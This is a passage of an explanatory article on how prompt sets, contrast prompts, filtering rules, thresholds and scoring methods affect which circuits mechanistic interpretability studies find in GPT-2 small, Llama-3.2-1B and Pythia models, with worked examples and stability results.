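# How prompt selection and convergence filters change mechanistic interpretability findings

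## How a mechanism is inferred from a set of prompts

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a neural network does by identifying the internal parts that do it. For a language model, the result is usually a *mechanism claim*, a statement that the model produces a behaviour by a particular internal process over a stated range of inputs. Researchers run the model on a set of prompts, interfere with its internal parts while it runs, and record which interventions change the output. They also discard some cases, for example by dropping prompts that the model answers wrongly or by applying a *convergence filter*, which keeps only cases in which a named quantity has settled within a stated tolerance. Because the result depends on the prompts as well as the model, selecting prompts or discarding cases differently can change which mechanism researchers infer.

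### The task and the parts of the model

Indirect object identification, a much-studied task, illustrates the whole procedure. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) asked how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is the indirect object, "Mary". They generated their prompts from 15 *templates*, fixed sentence frames with slots that a program fills with random names, places and items.

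A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a number, the logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The usual measure for this task is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, and it gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Its mean probability for the right name was only 49%, because words such as "the" and "them" are also possible continuations. The logit difference ignores those words, so a mechanism that researchers find with it concerns how the model ranks the two names, not how it comes to predict a name at all.

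GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each contains 12 attention heads, which move information from one position in the sentence to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at a single position. The heads and MLPs are the model's *components*. Each adds its output to a shared running total that later components read, so every component can influence every later one. An *edge* is a connection from one component's output to a later component's input. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. A *circuit* is a subset of the components and edges that, according to the researchers, produces the behaviour.

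### Patching one edge on one prompt

To test an edge, researchers need a second prompt that lacks the feature they are interested in. This is the *contrast prompt*, which papers often call the corrupted input. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally", after which "John" and "Mary" are about equally likely. *Activation patching* then takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the contrast prompt and save its activations, the values that its components output.
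2. Run the model on the original ("clean") prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite the value on one edge with the value saved from the contrast prompt. Let the rest of the model compute as usual and record the logit difference again.

The *score* of the edge on that prompt is the change:

score = patched output − clean output

In TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a tutorial for a widely used interpretability library, one pair of prompts has a logit difference of 4.276 on the clean prompt and −2.738 on the contrast prompt. If overwriting one edge lowered the clean value to 3.9, that edge's score would be −0.376. Overwriting every edge would reproduce the contrast run, for a total change of −7.014. A negative score means that the edge supports the behaviour, and a positive score means that it works against it. Wang and colleagues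 found heads that work against the behaviour by pushing the model away from the right name.

Patching can also run the other way, with clean activations restored into the contrast run, as the tutorial does. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions can find different components. Suppose a later component needs input from both A and B. Corrupting either one in the clean run breaks the behaviour, so both receive large scores, but restoring only one of them in the contrast run has no effect. If either A or B is sufficient by itself, corrupting one has no effect because the other still works, but restoring one is enough to recover the behaviour.

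### What the contrast prompt selects

Patching finds only components that handle the difference between the clean prompt and the contrast prompt. An activation that is identical on both scores zero, however much the model relies on it, because overwriting it changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda take a clean sentence in which John and Mary go to the store and John gives the milk, and list what patching traces for various changes to the names.

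| Names in the contrast prompt | What patching traces |
|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Alice | Where the model represents the names themselves |
| John and Mary … Mary | The identity and the position of the indirect object |
| Mary and John … Mary | The identity of the indirect object, with its position fixed |
| John and Mary … Alice | Features specific to the task, such as the fact that a name repeats |
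| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the relevant components |

Wang and colleagues used sentences with three unrelated names, as in the last row, and replaced a component's output with its average over many such sentences. They did not average over the ordinary task sentences because every one of those repeats a name. The average would still carry the information that a name had repeated, so a head that supplied this information would have seemed unnecessary. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, say that the contrast prompt largely defines the task. They note that if it replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the correct indirect object over a random name.

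### Averaging, thresholding and testing

The score for one edge on one prompt gives little information about a task, so researchers average it over many pairs of clean and contrast prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats this average over a finite dataset as an estimate of the quantity of interest, the edge's expected score over the whole distribution of prompt pairs.

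Averaging over prompts hides how much the results vary between them. In TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, eight prompts for this task have a mean logit difference of 3.552, almost exactly what Wang and colleagues obtained from 100,000 prompts, but the individual values range from 1.720 to 5.767. Two of the prompts begin "When Dan and Sid went to the shops" and differ only in who gives the apple, yet their logit differences are 1.720 and 5.281. Logit differences measure the whole model's output, but edge scores are averaged in the same way. An edge that scores +0.5 on half of the prompts and −0.5 on the rest averages zero and is excluded from the analysis, although it matters on every prompt.

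Researchers then turn the averages into a circuit by keeping the edges whose average score exceeds a threshold, or the *n* edges with the largest scores. Hanna and colleagues rank edges by absolute score, so that edges working against the behaviour stay in, and they aim for circuits with 1–2% of the model's edges, which is roughly 325 to 650 in GPT-2 small. They also delete any component that the selection leaves without incoming or outgoing edges. On a subject–verb agreement task, this removed every edge from one method's circuits of 100 and 200 edges, because the selected edges did not connect to each other. A threshold can also include one edge and exclude another when their scores differ by less than the measurement error.

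The last step tests what remains. *Faithfulness* is how closely the circuit, run with the rest of the model patched out, reproduces the behaviour of the full model. Hanna and colleagues run the clean prompts, give every edge outside the circuit its value from the contrast prompt, and calculate

faithfulness = (*m* − *b*′) / (*b* − *b*′)

where *m* is the performance of the circuit, *b* that of the full model on the clean prompts and *b*′ that of the full model on the contrast prompts. A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 that it does no better than the contrast run.

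The contrast prompt also affects this calculation through *b*′. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.55 and the circuit reaches 1.78. If the contrast prompts introduce a third name, *b*′ is close to zero and faithfulness is about 0.50. If they swap the two names, as in the TransformerLens demo, *b*′ is −3.55 and the same circuit output gives a faithfulness of 0.75. Faithfulness figures from studies with different contrast prompts are therefore hard to compare. Mueller and colleagues add that researchers use "faithfulness" for two separate aims, finding components that improve performance and finding all components that affect it in either direction.

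Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the difference between the circuit's performance and the full model's. Their circuit of 26 attention heads fell short by 0.46, which leaves 87% of the model's performance. A smaller baseline circuit, which left out several groups of heads, fell short by only 0.1. They still preferred the larger circuit because faithfulness does not show whether a circuit is complete. When they disabled the main heads that copy the right name to the output, the logit difference dropped by just 5% because backup heads copied the name instead. A circuit without those backups can score well on faithfulness but fail to match the model when the main heads are disabled.

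### A faster estimate of the scores

Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for each edge on each prompt. With 32,491 edges and 1,000 prompts, that is more than 32 million runs, for a model that is tiny by present standards. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) replaces these runs with an estimate called edge attribution patching. The method computes the gradient, which is how steeply the output changes as an edge's value starts to move away from its clean value, and multiplies it by the difference between the clean and contrast values. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all edges.

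The estimate assumes that the slope at the clean prompt holds for the whole distance, but often it does not. On a task about completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between estimated and exact scores (*R*² = 0.27). In the worst case, the slope at the clean prompt is zero, so the edge scores zero even if the output would change sharply a little further along.

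Hanna and colleagues designed *EAP-IG*, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, to deal with this. It blends the numerical representations of the contrast prompt and the clean prompt in several proportions, computes the gradient at each blend, and uses the average:

score ≈ (contrast activation − clean activation) × average gradient over *m* blends

They found that *m* = 5 was enough, so the method takes about five times as much computation as the simpler estimate but still far less than exact patching. (Their signs are opposite to those above because they apply the formula to a loss, the negative of the performance measure.) On subject–verb agreement, the simpler method's circuits were completely unfaithful below 1,000 edges, partly because it missed the edge from the input to the first MLP, which EAP-IG scored highly.

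EAP-IG is now a common choice, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one version of it has the best average performance on the MIB benchmark. But it is still an approximation, and it does poorly on indirect object identification. Hanna and colleagues found that its circuits for this task levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they scored edges by logit difference, while circuits from exact patching quickly passed 0.8. The shortfall did not appear when they scored edges by the change in the model's whole output distribution. A circuit's low faithfulness may therefore be due to the estimator and the measure as much as to the model.

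### From a circuit to a claim about a task

To get from a list of edges to a mechanism, Wang and colleagues also examined what each group of heads does. They inferred a three-step procedure: identify the names in the sentence, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Part of their evidence was that the heads they credit with the final step copy names. When these heads were given a name to attend to, it was among their five strongest outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

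Which sentences does this account cover? Four sets of prompts stand behind a claim of this kind:

- the *population*, meaning all the inputs that the claim is about;
- the *candidate prompts*, which the researchers generate or collect to represent the population;
- the *retained prompts*, meaning the candidates that pass an *eligibility rule*, the stated condition for entering the analysis;
- the *analysed sample*, the prompts on which the researchers actually compute scores.

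The prompts in a study may not represent the whole task. The 15 templates always introduce two names and then repeat one of them. Wang and colleagues also tried passages that repeat both. In one, John and Mary go to the store, an extra sentence says that Mary had a good day, and then John gives the milk to someone the model has to name. An English speaker would call this the same task, but GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. Adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors, because the error rate was only 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead of Mary. Some heads in the circuit also attended to the additional "Mary", which the original analysis did not cover. The three-step account is well supported for sentences from these templates, but showing that it describes how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects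 in English would take evidence from other sentences. Heimersheim and Nanda note that activation patching always relies on a distribution of prompts and does not show how a model behaves outside it.

Eligibility rules then determine which candidate prompts are kept. For a task about gender bias, Hanna and colleagues generated 2,704 prompts and kept 986, so that stereotypically male and female professions were equally frequent. The *retention rate*, the share of candidates that pass, was 36%. For a task about categories ("diamonds, and other", which should continue with "gems"), they kept only the 198 prompts on which the probability of right answers exceeded that of wrong ones by at least 0.1. Unlike the balancing rule, this one selects prompts by the model's own success, so the resulting circuit describes cases that GPT-2 small handles with some confidence. There is a good argument for selecting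 this way, since a model that cannot do a task may have no mechanism for it, and Mueller and colleagues say that a model should generally perform a task well before anyone analyses it. But any claim about the mechanism should then be explicitly limited to prompts that pass the rule.

Researchers normally analyse either all of the retained prompts or a random sample of them. Hanna and colleagues used 1,000 sentences for indirect object identification, and the TransformerLens demo uses eight.

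Anyone who refers to "the circuit" for a task assumes that all four sets agree and that a single mechanism serves every prompt in them. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that papers often use the term this way, as in "the IOI circuit" (for indirect object identification), and that recent work gives increasing reason to question this usage.

### Comparing two circuits

When researchers repeat an analysis with other prompts, they usually measure how similar the two circuits are with the *Jaccard index*, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. If two circuits have 20 edges each and share 15, together they contain 20 + 20 − 15 = 25 different edges, so the index is 15/25 = 0.6. This is lower than the three quarters of its edges that each circuit shares with the other, because the denominator includes the unshared edges of both circuits. An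 index of 0.6 is still far above chance, since two random sets of 20 edges from the 32,491 in GPT-2 small would almost never share even one.

The index also drops when circuits differ in size, even when one contains the other. A 20-edge circuit inside a 40-edge circuit scores 0.5. The index does not measure what the circuits do, so Hanna and colleagues advise testing faithfulness separately from overlap.

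An index of 0.6 can come about in three quite different ways.

Sampling noise is the simplest reason that two sets of prompts can produce different circuits. For example, 15 edges might have average scores well above the threshold while ten others lie very close to it. In one random sample of prompts, five of the ten score above the threshold, and in a second sample from the same population, the other five do. The two circuits then share only 15 of the 25 edges found in at least one of them, although the model and the task are the same. Using more prompts helps because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many prompts halve it. Méloux and colleagues found that resampling the prompts can change circuits considerably, so sampling noise is a practical concern even with standard datasets.

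The prompt population may also have changed. If the second analysis uses new templates, a stricter eligibility rule or contrast prompts that fix the position of the indirect object, five edges that carry position information may score lower while five others score higher. Both circuits can be accurate for their own populations. A larger sample would only confirm the difference, so the remedy is to state which population each circuit describes.

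Finally, the model may contain more than one valid circuit. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that runs two identical circuits side by side and needs only one to succeed, so either alone is perfectly faithful. In the 20-edge example, the 15 shared edges could feed two interchangeable routes of five edges each, and a method that looks for a small circuit could return either one. Méloux and colleagues call this non-identifiability and note that it would persist even with unlimited data. They also caution that unstable circuits do not prove non-identifiability, because noise and approximation error can cause the same instability. Distinguishing these causes takes further experiments, such as a *transfer test*, which checks whether a circuit found on one set of prompts still works on another.

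## How far the result moves when prompts are redrawn

A comparison between two sets of prompts needs a baseline for sampling noise. Suppose new templates produce a circuit whose Jaccard index with the old one is 0.6. To check whether the templates are responsible, researchers can redraw prompts from the old templates and repeat the analysis with the same model, task and method. The comparison is evidence that the templates matter if circuits from the redrawn batches agree at 0.95, but not if they also agree at about 0.6.

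Méloux and colleagues measured this baseline in GPT-2 small and two newer models, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The tasks were indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, the model reads a sentence such as "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11" and should continue with a number above 42. In the contrast prompt, the first year ends in "01" instead, so almost any continuation is acceptable.

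### Variation between individual prompts

Before looking at circuits, Méloux and colleagues measured how much a single edge's score varies from prompt to prompt. They used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the edge's score divided by the absolute value of its mean. With exact patching, this ratio was often close to 0.5, so an edge with a mean score of 0.10 would have a standard deviation of about 0.05. Exact patching involves no approximation, so this spread reflects real differences in how much the edge matters on each prompt.

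The fast estimate, edge attribution patching, often has a coefficient of variation above 1, meaning the standard deviation is larger than the mean. Its scores generally have a smaller mean and a smaller spread than the exact scores, but the mean shrinks proportionally more. Exact patching is so slow that Méloux and colleagues could compare the two methods only in GPT-2 small, on Greater-Than and indirect object identification. For the Llama models, they had only the approximate scores.

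Averaging over prompts reduces the variation. With a coefficient of variation of 1, the standard error is 10% of the mean for 100 prompts and about 3% for 1,000. Errors of this size matter mainly because researchers use the averages to decide which edges belong to the circuit.

### Variation between circuits

To see how the circuits change, Méloux and colleagues redrew the prompts in three ways and ran EAP-IG on each new dataset:

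- *Bootstrap resampling* draws prompts at random from the original dataset until the new one is equally large. Each prompt goes back into the pool after a draw, so some appear several times and others not at all. They made 100 such datasets.
- New datasets come from the same generating process as the original.
- Paraphrased datasets express the original prompts in different words.

They then calculated the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits and each circuit's *circuit error*, the share of prompts on which its prediction differs from the full model's. The first and third columns of figures below show their averages. Their paraphrasing averages cover five combinations of model and task, while the others cover eight, because they did not paraphrase the subject–verb agreement prompts. The remaining columns give averages for all three procedures over the same five combinations.

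| How the prompts changed | Mean Jaccard | Same five combinations | Mean circuit error | Same five combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.43 | 0.440 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 | 0.300 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.80 | 0.150 | 0.15 |

Two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges when their index is 0.561, and about 88% when it is 0.790. On the five common combinations, paraphrasing gives only slightly lower circuit error than new datasets. Its larger apparent advantage came from leaving out a task with high errors.

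The averages also hide large differences between models and tasks. For GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement, the index is 1.00, but the circuit has only one edge. Without that case, the bootstrap average falls to 0.50. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Greater-Than, the index is 0.33, which means two circuits of equal size share about half of their edges.

Méloux and colleagues found lower stability in the larger models. On indirect object identification, the bootstrap index was 0.67 for GPT-2 small, 0.39 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.34 for its Instruct version. However, the Llama circuits' predictions also differed from the full model's on about two thirds of the prompts, so their instability may reflect the method's failure on these models more than how the models work. On subject–verb agreement, the Llama circuits were more stable, with indices of 0.66 and 0.69, but still disagreed with the full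 model on at least three quarters of the prompts.

### Why bootstrap resampling looks worst

One possible reason is that bootstrap datasets contain fewer distinct prompts. Each resample draws *N* prompts with replacement from the original *N*, so a given prompt has a (1 − 1/*N*)^*N* chance of being left out, or about 37% when *N* is large. A resample therefore contains about 63% of the original prompts, and the repeated ones receive extra weight. Its average is about as noisy as an average over *N*/2 distinct prompts.

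But two resamples of the same dataset also have many prompts in common, which makes their averages more alike. For a simple average, this cancels the effect of repeated prompts. If the scores have variance σ², the difference between two bootstrap averages has a variance of about 2σ²/*N*, the same as for two independent datasets of *N* prompts. This is why statisticians can use the bootstrap to imitate fresh sampling. Repeated prompts alone should not produce a gap as large as that between 0.561 and 0.790.

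The three procedures may have started from different prompts or settings. For indirect object identification, Méloux and colleagues used both a dataset from Hanna and colleagues and the generator from Wang and colleagues. In Llama-3.2-1B, the mean circuit error on this task was 0.66 with bootstrap resampling but 0.15 with new datasets, a difference that redrawing equivalent prompts is unlikely to produce. Méloux and colleagues infer that the general mechanism is somewhat more robust to changes of wording than to sampling noise, but a proper test would need all three procedures to start from the same prompts. The results do show that circuits for one model and task can differ considerably when only the sample changes.

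### How a threshold magnifies small changes

Suppose two edges have true average scores of 0.050 and 0.048, and the circuit has room for only one of them. With 100 prompts and a coefficient of variation of 0.5, each average has a standard error of about 0.0025. If the errors are independent, the weaker edge has the higher average in about 29% of samples. With a coefficient of 1, that rises to about 39%, and reducing it to 5% would take roughly 3,400 prompts.

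The averages change by only a few percent, but the edge goes from included to excluded. Losing this edge changes the Jaccard index as much as losing the most important edge in the circuit would. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that weighting edges by importance might reveal a stable core with changing edges around it.

Their selection rule can magnify the effect further. It starts with the 30 edges that have the largest absolute scores. If these contain no path from the model's input to its output, it adds more edges, up to 2,000, until there is one. A borderline edge that completes the path early in one sample may score slightly lower in another, and the search may then have to add many others before reaching it. Méloux and colleagues argue that any method that averages scores over a finite dataset and then selects a discrete set of edges, not just EAP-IG, can turn small fluctuations into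 different circuits.

In GPT-2 small, the Jaccard indices sometimes cluster around several values. This could mean that the method alternates between a few distinct circuits, but Méloux and colleagues note that a handful of borderline edges could produce the same pattern.

### Changing the contrast prompt or the settings

Changing the contrast prompt, unlike redrawing prompts, can change the question being tested. Méloux and colleagues examined this in GPT-2 small by making the contrast prompt from the clean one, adding random noise to its token embeddings at strengths from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the noise strength, and the agreement between them was most variable at around 0.2. Weak noise shows which edges respond to a slight disturbance, while strong noise removes much more of the information in the sentence. A circuit that appears at only one strength may still be real, but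 any claim about the mechanism has to state that strength.

Settings within the method can matter even more. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Greater-Than, Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations with a reference they call the median circuit. Four of the seven use the same version of EAP-IG, and the table below shows three of those. They differ in whether they sum scores or take the median, and in whether they replace activations with their averages or with activations from the contrast prompt. The number of shared edges is calculated from the circuit sizes and the index.

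| Configuration | Edges | Shared with reference | Jaccard | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, average activations (reference) | 28 | 28 | 1.000 | 0.19 |
| Sum, contrast activations | 16 | 16 | 0.571 | 0.20 |
| Median, contrast activations | 10 | 3 | 0.086 | 0.20 |

The figure of 0.086 results from changing two settings at once. Changing only the replacement activations gives a smaller circuit that lies entirely inside the reference, so its index of 0.571 reflects the difference in size. Switching from a sum to a median then replaces most of the edges. Circuit error is nearly the same in all three cases, so it gives little reason to prefer one circuit over another.

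The index can be even more misleading when circuits differ greatly in size. The lowest value for either Llama model, 0.016, comes from Llama-3.2-1B on indirect object identification, where one configuration selected 448 edges and the reference had seven. That is the highest possible index for circuits of those sizes (7/448), so the larger circuit contains all seven edges of the smaller one.

In GPT-2 small, three configurations of EAP-IG found the same 20 edges for indirect object identification. But when the method blended internal activations instead of inputs, it found five edges, only one of which was among those 20.

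Méloux and colleagues also varied several settings and the resampling procedure together, which gave 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges (1.4%) appeared in any circuit, although the method rarely selected the same subset of them twice. Of those 464 edges, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and the most frequent, from a late MLP to the output, appeared in 91.5%.

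### Earlier evidence from ablation tests

Researchers knew before these experiments that the evaluation of a circuit depends on how they disable the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined *ablation*, the general term for overwriting part of a model to remove its contribution. They identified six choices:

- how finely to divide the model;
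- whether to overwrite components, edges or whole paths;
- what value to insert;
- which token positions to change;
- whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it;
- whether to overwrite the circuit or everything outside it.

Seven earlier studies all used different combinations.

Miller and colleagues retested the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found for indirect object identification. In the original test, the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Overwriting edges instead of components raised this figure, and the median was well above 100% when the test also used the token positions specified in the original hypothesis. Inserting activations from individual contrast prompts instead of averages lowered the figure, as did overwriting every token position. Some combinations of these choices gave results below 0%, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name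 a higher logit than the correct one.

The result also depended on whether recovery was calculated before or after averaging across prompts. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4.0 and 0.1 on two prompts, while the circuit has 3.6 and 0.5. Averaging first and then dividing gives a recovery of 100%. Calculating recovery for each prompt first gives 90% and 500%, which average 295%. On real prompts, Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

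Miller and colleagues also tested tiny transformers compiled from written programs, so the correct algorithm is known. One of these models calculates the proportion of characters so far that are the letter "x". One of its edges carries information about the position of each token, which the model needs but which is the same for every input. Replacing the edge's activation with one from another input therefore has no effect, so this test excludes the edge from the circuit, whereas replacing it with zeros destroys the information and so includes the edge. An earlier study had graded three automatic methods against the circuit defined by zeros, although the methods used activations from other inputs, and they had appeared to miss part of it. When Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges and graded against the circuit defined by activations from other inputs, all three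 methods recovered it perfectly.

Two groups can therefore use the same prompts and an accurate method but still find different circuits, because their ablations define different tasks. Miller and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot identify the best circuit for a set of prompts without specifying the ablation and the performance measure.

### Reducing noise with conductance

A better estimate of the scores could remove the part of the instability that comes from approximation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, developed a method for this called conductance-based edge attribution patching, or CEAP. Like EAP-IG, it follows the model as the input moves gradually from the contrast prompt to the clean one. The methods differ in how they combine the measurements:

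1. Divide the move into *K* equal steps.
2. At each step *k*, record the activation on the edge, *a*ₖ, and the gradient of the output with respect to it, *g*ₖ.
3. For EAP-IG, average the gradients and multiply by the total change in the activation: score = (*a*_K − *a*₀) × average of *g*ₖ.
4. For CEAP, multiply each gradient by the change in the activation during that step and add the results: score = sum of *g*ₖ × (*a*ₖ₊₁ − *a*ₖ).

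An activation consists of many numbers, so both methods apply their formula to each number and add up the results. In these formulas, a positive score means the edge supports the behaviour.

EAP-IG weights every gradient equally, as though the activation changed by the same amount at each step. In a real network, equal steps in the input can change the activation by very unequal amounts. An example adapted from the proof by Wu and colleagues has two edges whose effects add up.

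| | Edge A | Edge B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation change in each of three steps | 1/3, 1, 1/3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Gradient in each step | 1, 0, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| EAP-IG score | 5/3 × 2/3 = 1.11 | 3 × 1/3 = 1.00 |
| CEAP score | 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 0.67 | 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1.00 |
| Actual effect on the output | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Edge A's activation changes most during the second step, when it has no effect on the output. EAP-IG still counts that change and ranks A above B, while CEAP measures both effects correctly. Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches. The proof does not extend to a whole transformer, where later layers combine the branches in more complicated ways.

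To test stability, Wu and colleagues used about 10,000 prompts for each of the same three tasks and drew four subsamples of 1,000 without replacement. They calculated the Jaccard index for each of the six pairs of resulting circuits and averaged the six values at a range of circuit sizes. They did this for GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models, and analysed each template separately, having found that different templates activate different circuits. CEAP's circuits were about as stable as EAP-IG's or more stable. The results are curves for each model and template, with no overall figure for the gain. Each average rests on only four subsamples, so small differences between the curves mean little.

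Stability improved, but faithfulness did not improve consistently. Wu and colleagues suggest that disabling the edges outside the circuit changes how activations move through the model, so the path that CEAP used to calculate the scores no longer applies. Both methods used 200 steps, although Hanna and colleagues had found five sufficient for EAP-IG. Using the same number makes the comparison fair, but it does not show how much CEAP helps with fewer steps. A better estimator also cannot remove the variation between prompts that appears even with exact patching, and only a larger sample reduces the effect of that variation on the average.

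### Measuring the noise in a new study

Researchers can measure the noise level of their own analysis in five steps:

1. Fix the model, the eligibility rule, the way of making contrast prompts, the scoring method and the threshold.
2. Redraw the prompts. If a program generates them, create new datasets of the same size. If the dataset is fixed, use bootstrap resampling and keep each clean prompt together with its contrast prompt. Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 resamples.
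3. Rerun the whole pipeline on each dataset, including filtering, scoring, averaging, edge selection and the removal of disconnected edges.
4. Record the size and faithfulness of each circuit and the Jaccard index of each pair. Méloux and colleagues followed the common practice of testing a circuit on the prompts used to find it, but separate prompts would also show whether it generalises.
5. For each edge, report the percentage of circuits that contain it.

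Repeating the analysis on bootstrap datasets often takes less compute than expected. If the method averages scores that it computes separately for each prompt, researchers can save those scores once and average them again for every bootstrap dataset. Only the faithfulness tests then need new runs of the model. One hundred circuits give 4,950 pairs, but each circuit appears in 99 of them, so the precision of the average index depends on the number of redraws, not the number of pairs.

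Edge frequencies give information that the average index does not. In the earlier example of two 20-edge circuits that share 15 edges, repeated sampling might find those 15 in nearly every circuit and ten others in about half. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026), a study of image models, grouped edges into those that appeared in more than 90% of runs, in 50–90% and in fewer than 50%. It also found that stability rose steadily with dataset size. Checking which of the less frequent edges appear together is also useful. If five edges always replace another five as a group, the model may contain alternative routes. Edges that appear independently of one another are more likely to be borderline cases.

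Some methods decide which components to keep based on how often each one is selected as the dataset varies. *Certified Circuits* (2026) randomly deletes examples from the dataset 1,000 times and includes a component only if its probability of selection exceeds a threshold. The method makes no decision about borderline components. The reported circuit is more stable partly because it leaves out these components, whose selection is most likely to change.

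Researchers also need to distinguish the uncertainty in an edge's score from the uncertainty in its bootstrap mean. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, keep edges whose scores have a consistent sign. They calculate a confidence interval as μ ± *z*σ/√τ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of an edge's score over τ bootstrap runs, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. But σ already estimates the standard error that comes from the choice of prompts. Dividing it by √τ gives the standard error of the bootstrap mean, which shrinks as runs are added even if the dataset stays the same. If an edge has μ = 0.010 and σ = 0.020 over 100 runs, the formula gives an interval of 0.006 to 0.014, which excludes zero. Yet if the scores were normally distributed, about 31% of them would be negative. Reporting the percentage of runs with each sign avoids the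 problem.

An edge that a method selects reliably across prompts does not necessarily have a large effect. *CIRCUS* (2026) varies the analysis settings instead of the prompts and measures how often each edge survives. Only 2.5% of edges survived every configuration, and 73% had a stability score below 0.5. The rank correlation between an edge's stability and the effect of ablating it was 0.29, so researchers still need to test frequently selected edges by intervening on them.

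## Covering more than one wording or template

Resampling prompts from one template shows how precisely a circuit describes that template, but not whether it describes other sentences that pose the same task. Suppose every prompt has the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", so that the indirect object is always the first name. A model could complete these prompts by finding the name that occurs only once or by copying the first name. Both procedures always give the right answer, so another thousand prompts with different names would not distinguish them. Changing the opening to "When John and Mary went to the store" would distinguish them, because copying the first name would then give "John" instead of "Mary".

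A template can also add a step that has little to do with the task. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) compared circuits in Pythia-160M for a sentence about two people "working at" a store and one about two people "commuting to" a station. "Commuting to" puts an extra "to" in the sentence, and an attention head helps the model mark the later "to" as the one that introduces the recipient. Anyone who analysed only the commuting template could mistake this step for part of indirect object identification.

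### Comparing circuits prompt by prompt

An average over mixed templates does not reveal whether they use different circuits, so Wu and colleagues analysed prompts individually. They took 1,000 prompts for one task, written in various templates, and scored every edge on each prompt with CEAP, their conductance-based method. They then compared the prompts in two ways:

- They ranked the edges by absolute score on each prompt and used UMAP, a technique for drawing high-dimensional data on a plane, to place prompts with similar rankings close together.
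- They built a circuit for each prompt and calculated the Jaccard index of every pair. All the circuits had the same size, chosen so that faithfulness was on average within 0.2 of its ideal value of 1.

Wu and colleagues found that the prompts for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small split into two groups of templates. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Noise in the single-prompt scores cannot explain this, because it would also have reduced the overlap within groups. Circuits also depended on the template for indirect object identification and Greater-Than, and for all three tasks in Pythia-160M.

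The agreement templates differ in which noun the verb must agree with. In "The [noun] from the [nouns]", it is the first noun, so the model must carry information about that noun across the sentence. In "The [nouns] that the [noun]", it is the last word, so the information is already at the position where the model predicts the verb. The contrast prompts change whichever noun the verb agrees with, so patching traces a different path in each template. This may account for much of the split. If so, the split would still reflect a real difference in how the model works, but one caused by sentence structure rather than superficial wording.

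Wu and colleagues describe a circuit that promoted plural verbs on one prompt. When they patched the same circuit on another prompt, the intervention promoted singular verbs.

### Sparse training as a remedy

If models use different circuits for different templates, training might make them use only one. Earlier researchers had trained transformers with most of their weights fixed at zero and found that these sparse models had smaller task circuits. Wu and colleagues tested whether this was because the sparse models had merged the circuits for different templates.

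The sparse models were built for Python code, so Wu and colleagues wrote two new tasks. One is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, in templates such as function calls, loops and error messages. The other is to predict whether a colon and a line break come next, as they do after "else" but not after "elif".

The sparse models still used different circuits for different templates. Circuits for different templates overlapped more as the number of nonzero weights fell, but so did circuits for different *tasks*, by an amount comparable to the increase between templates of the quotation task. A sparse model has fewer connections, so unrelated computations may have to share them. Wu and colleagues leave open how much of the increase reflects this sharing and how much reflects a more unified algorithm. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that sparsity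 solves the problem.

### Tracing a circuit from one forward pass

The circuits that Wu and colleagues found depend on contrast prompts, which change with the template. Franco and colleagues avoid contrast prompts by using ACC++, a method based on "attention-causal communication". The method is meant to explain why each attention head attended to a particular token.

A head's attention from a token *d* to an earlier token *s* depends on a score

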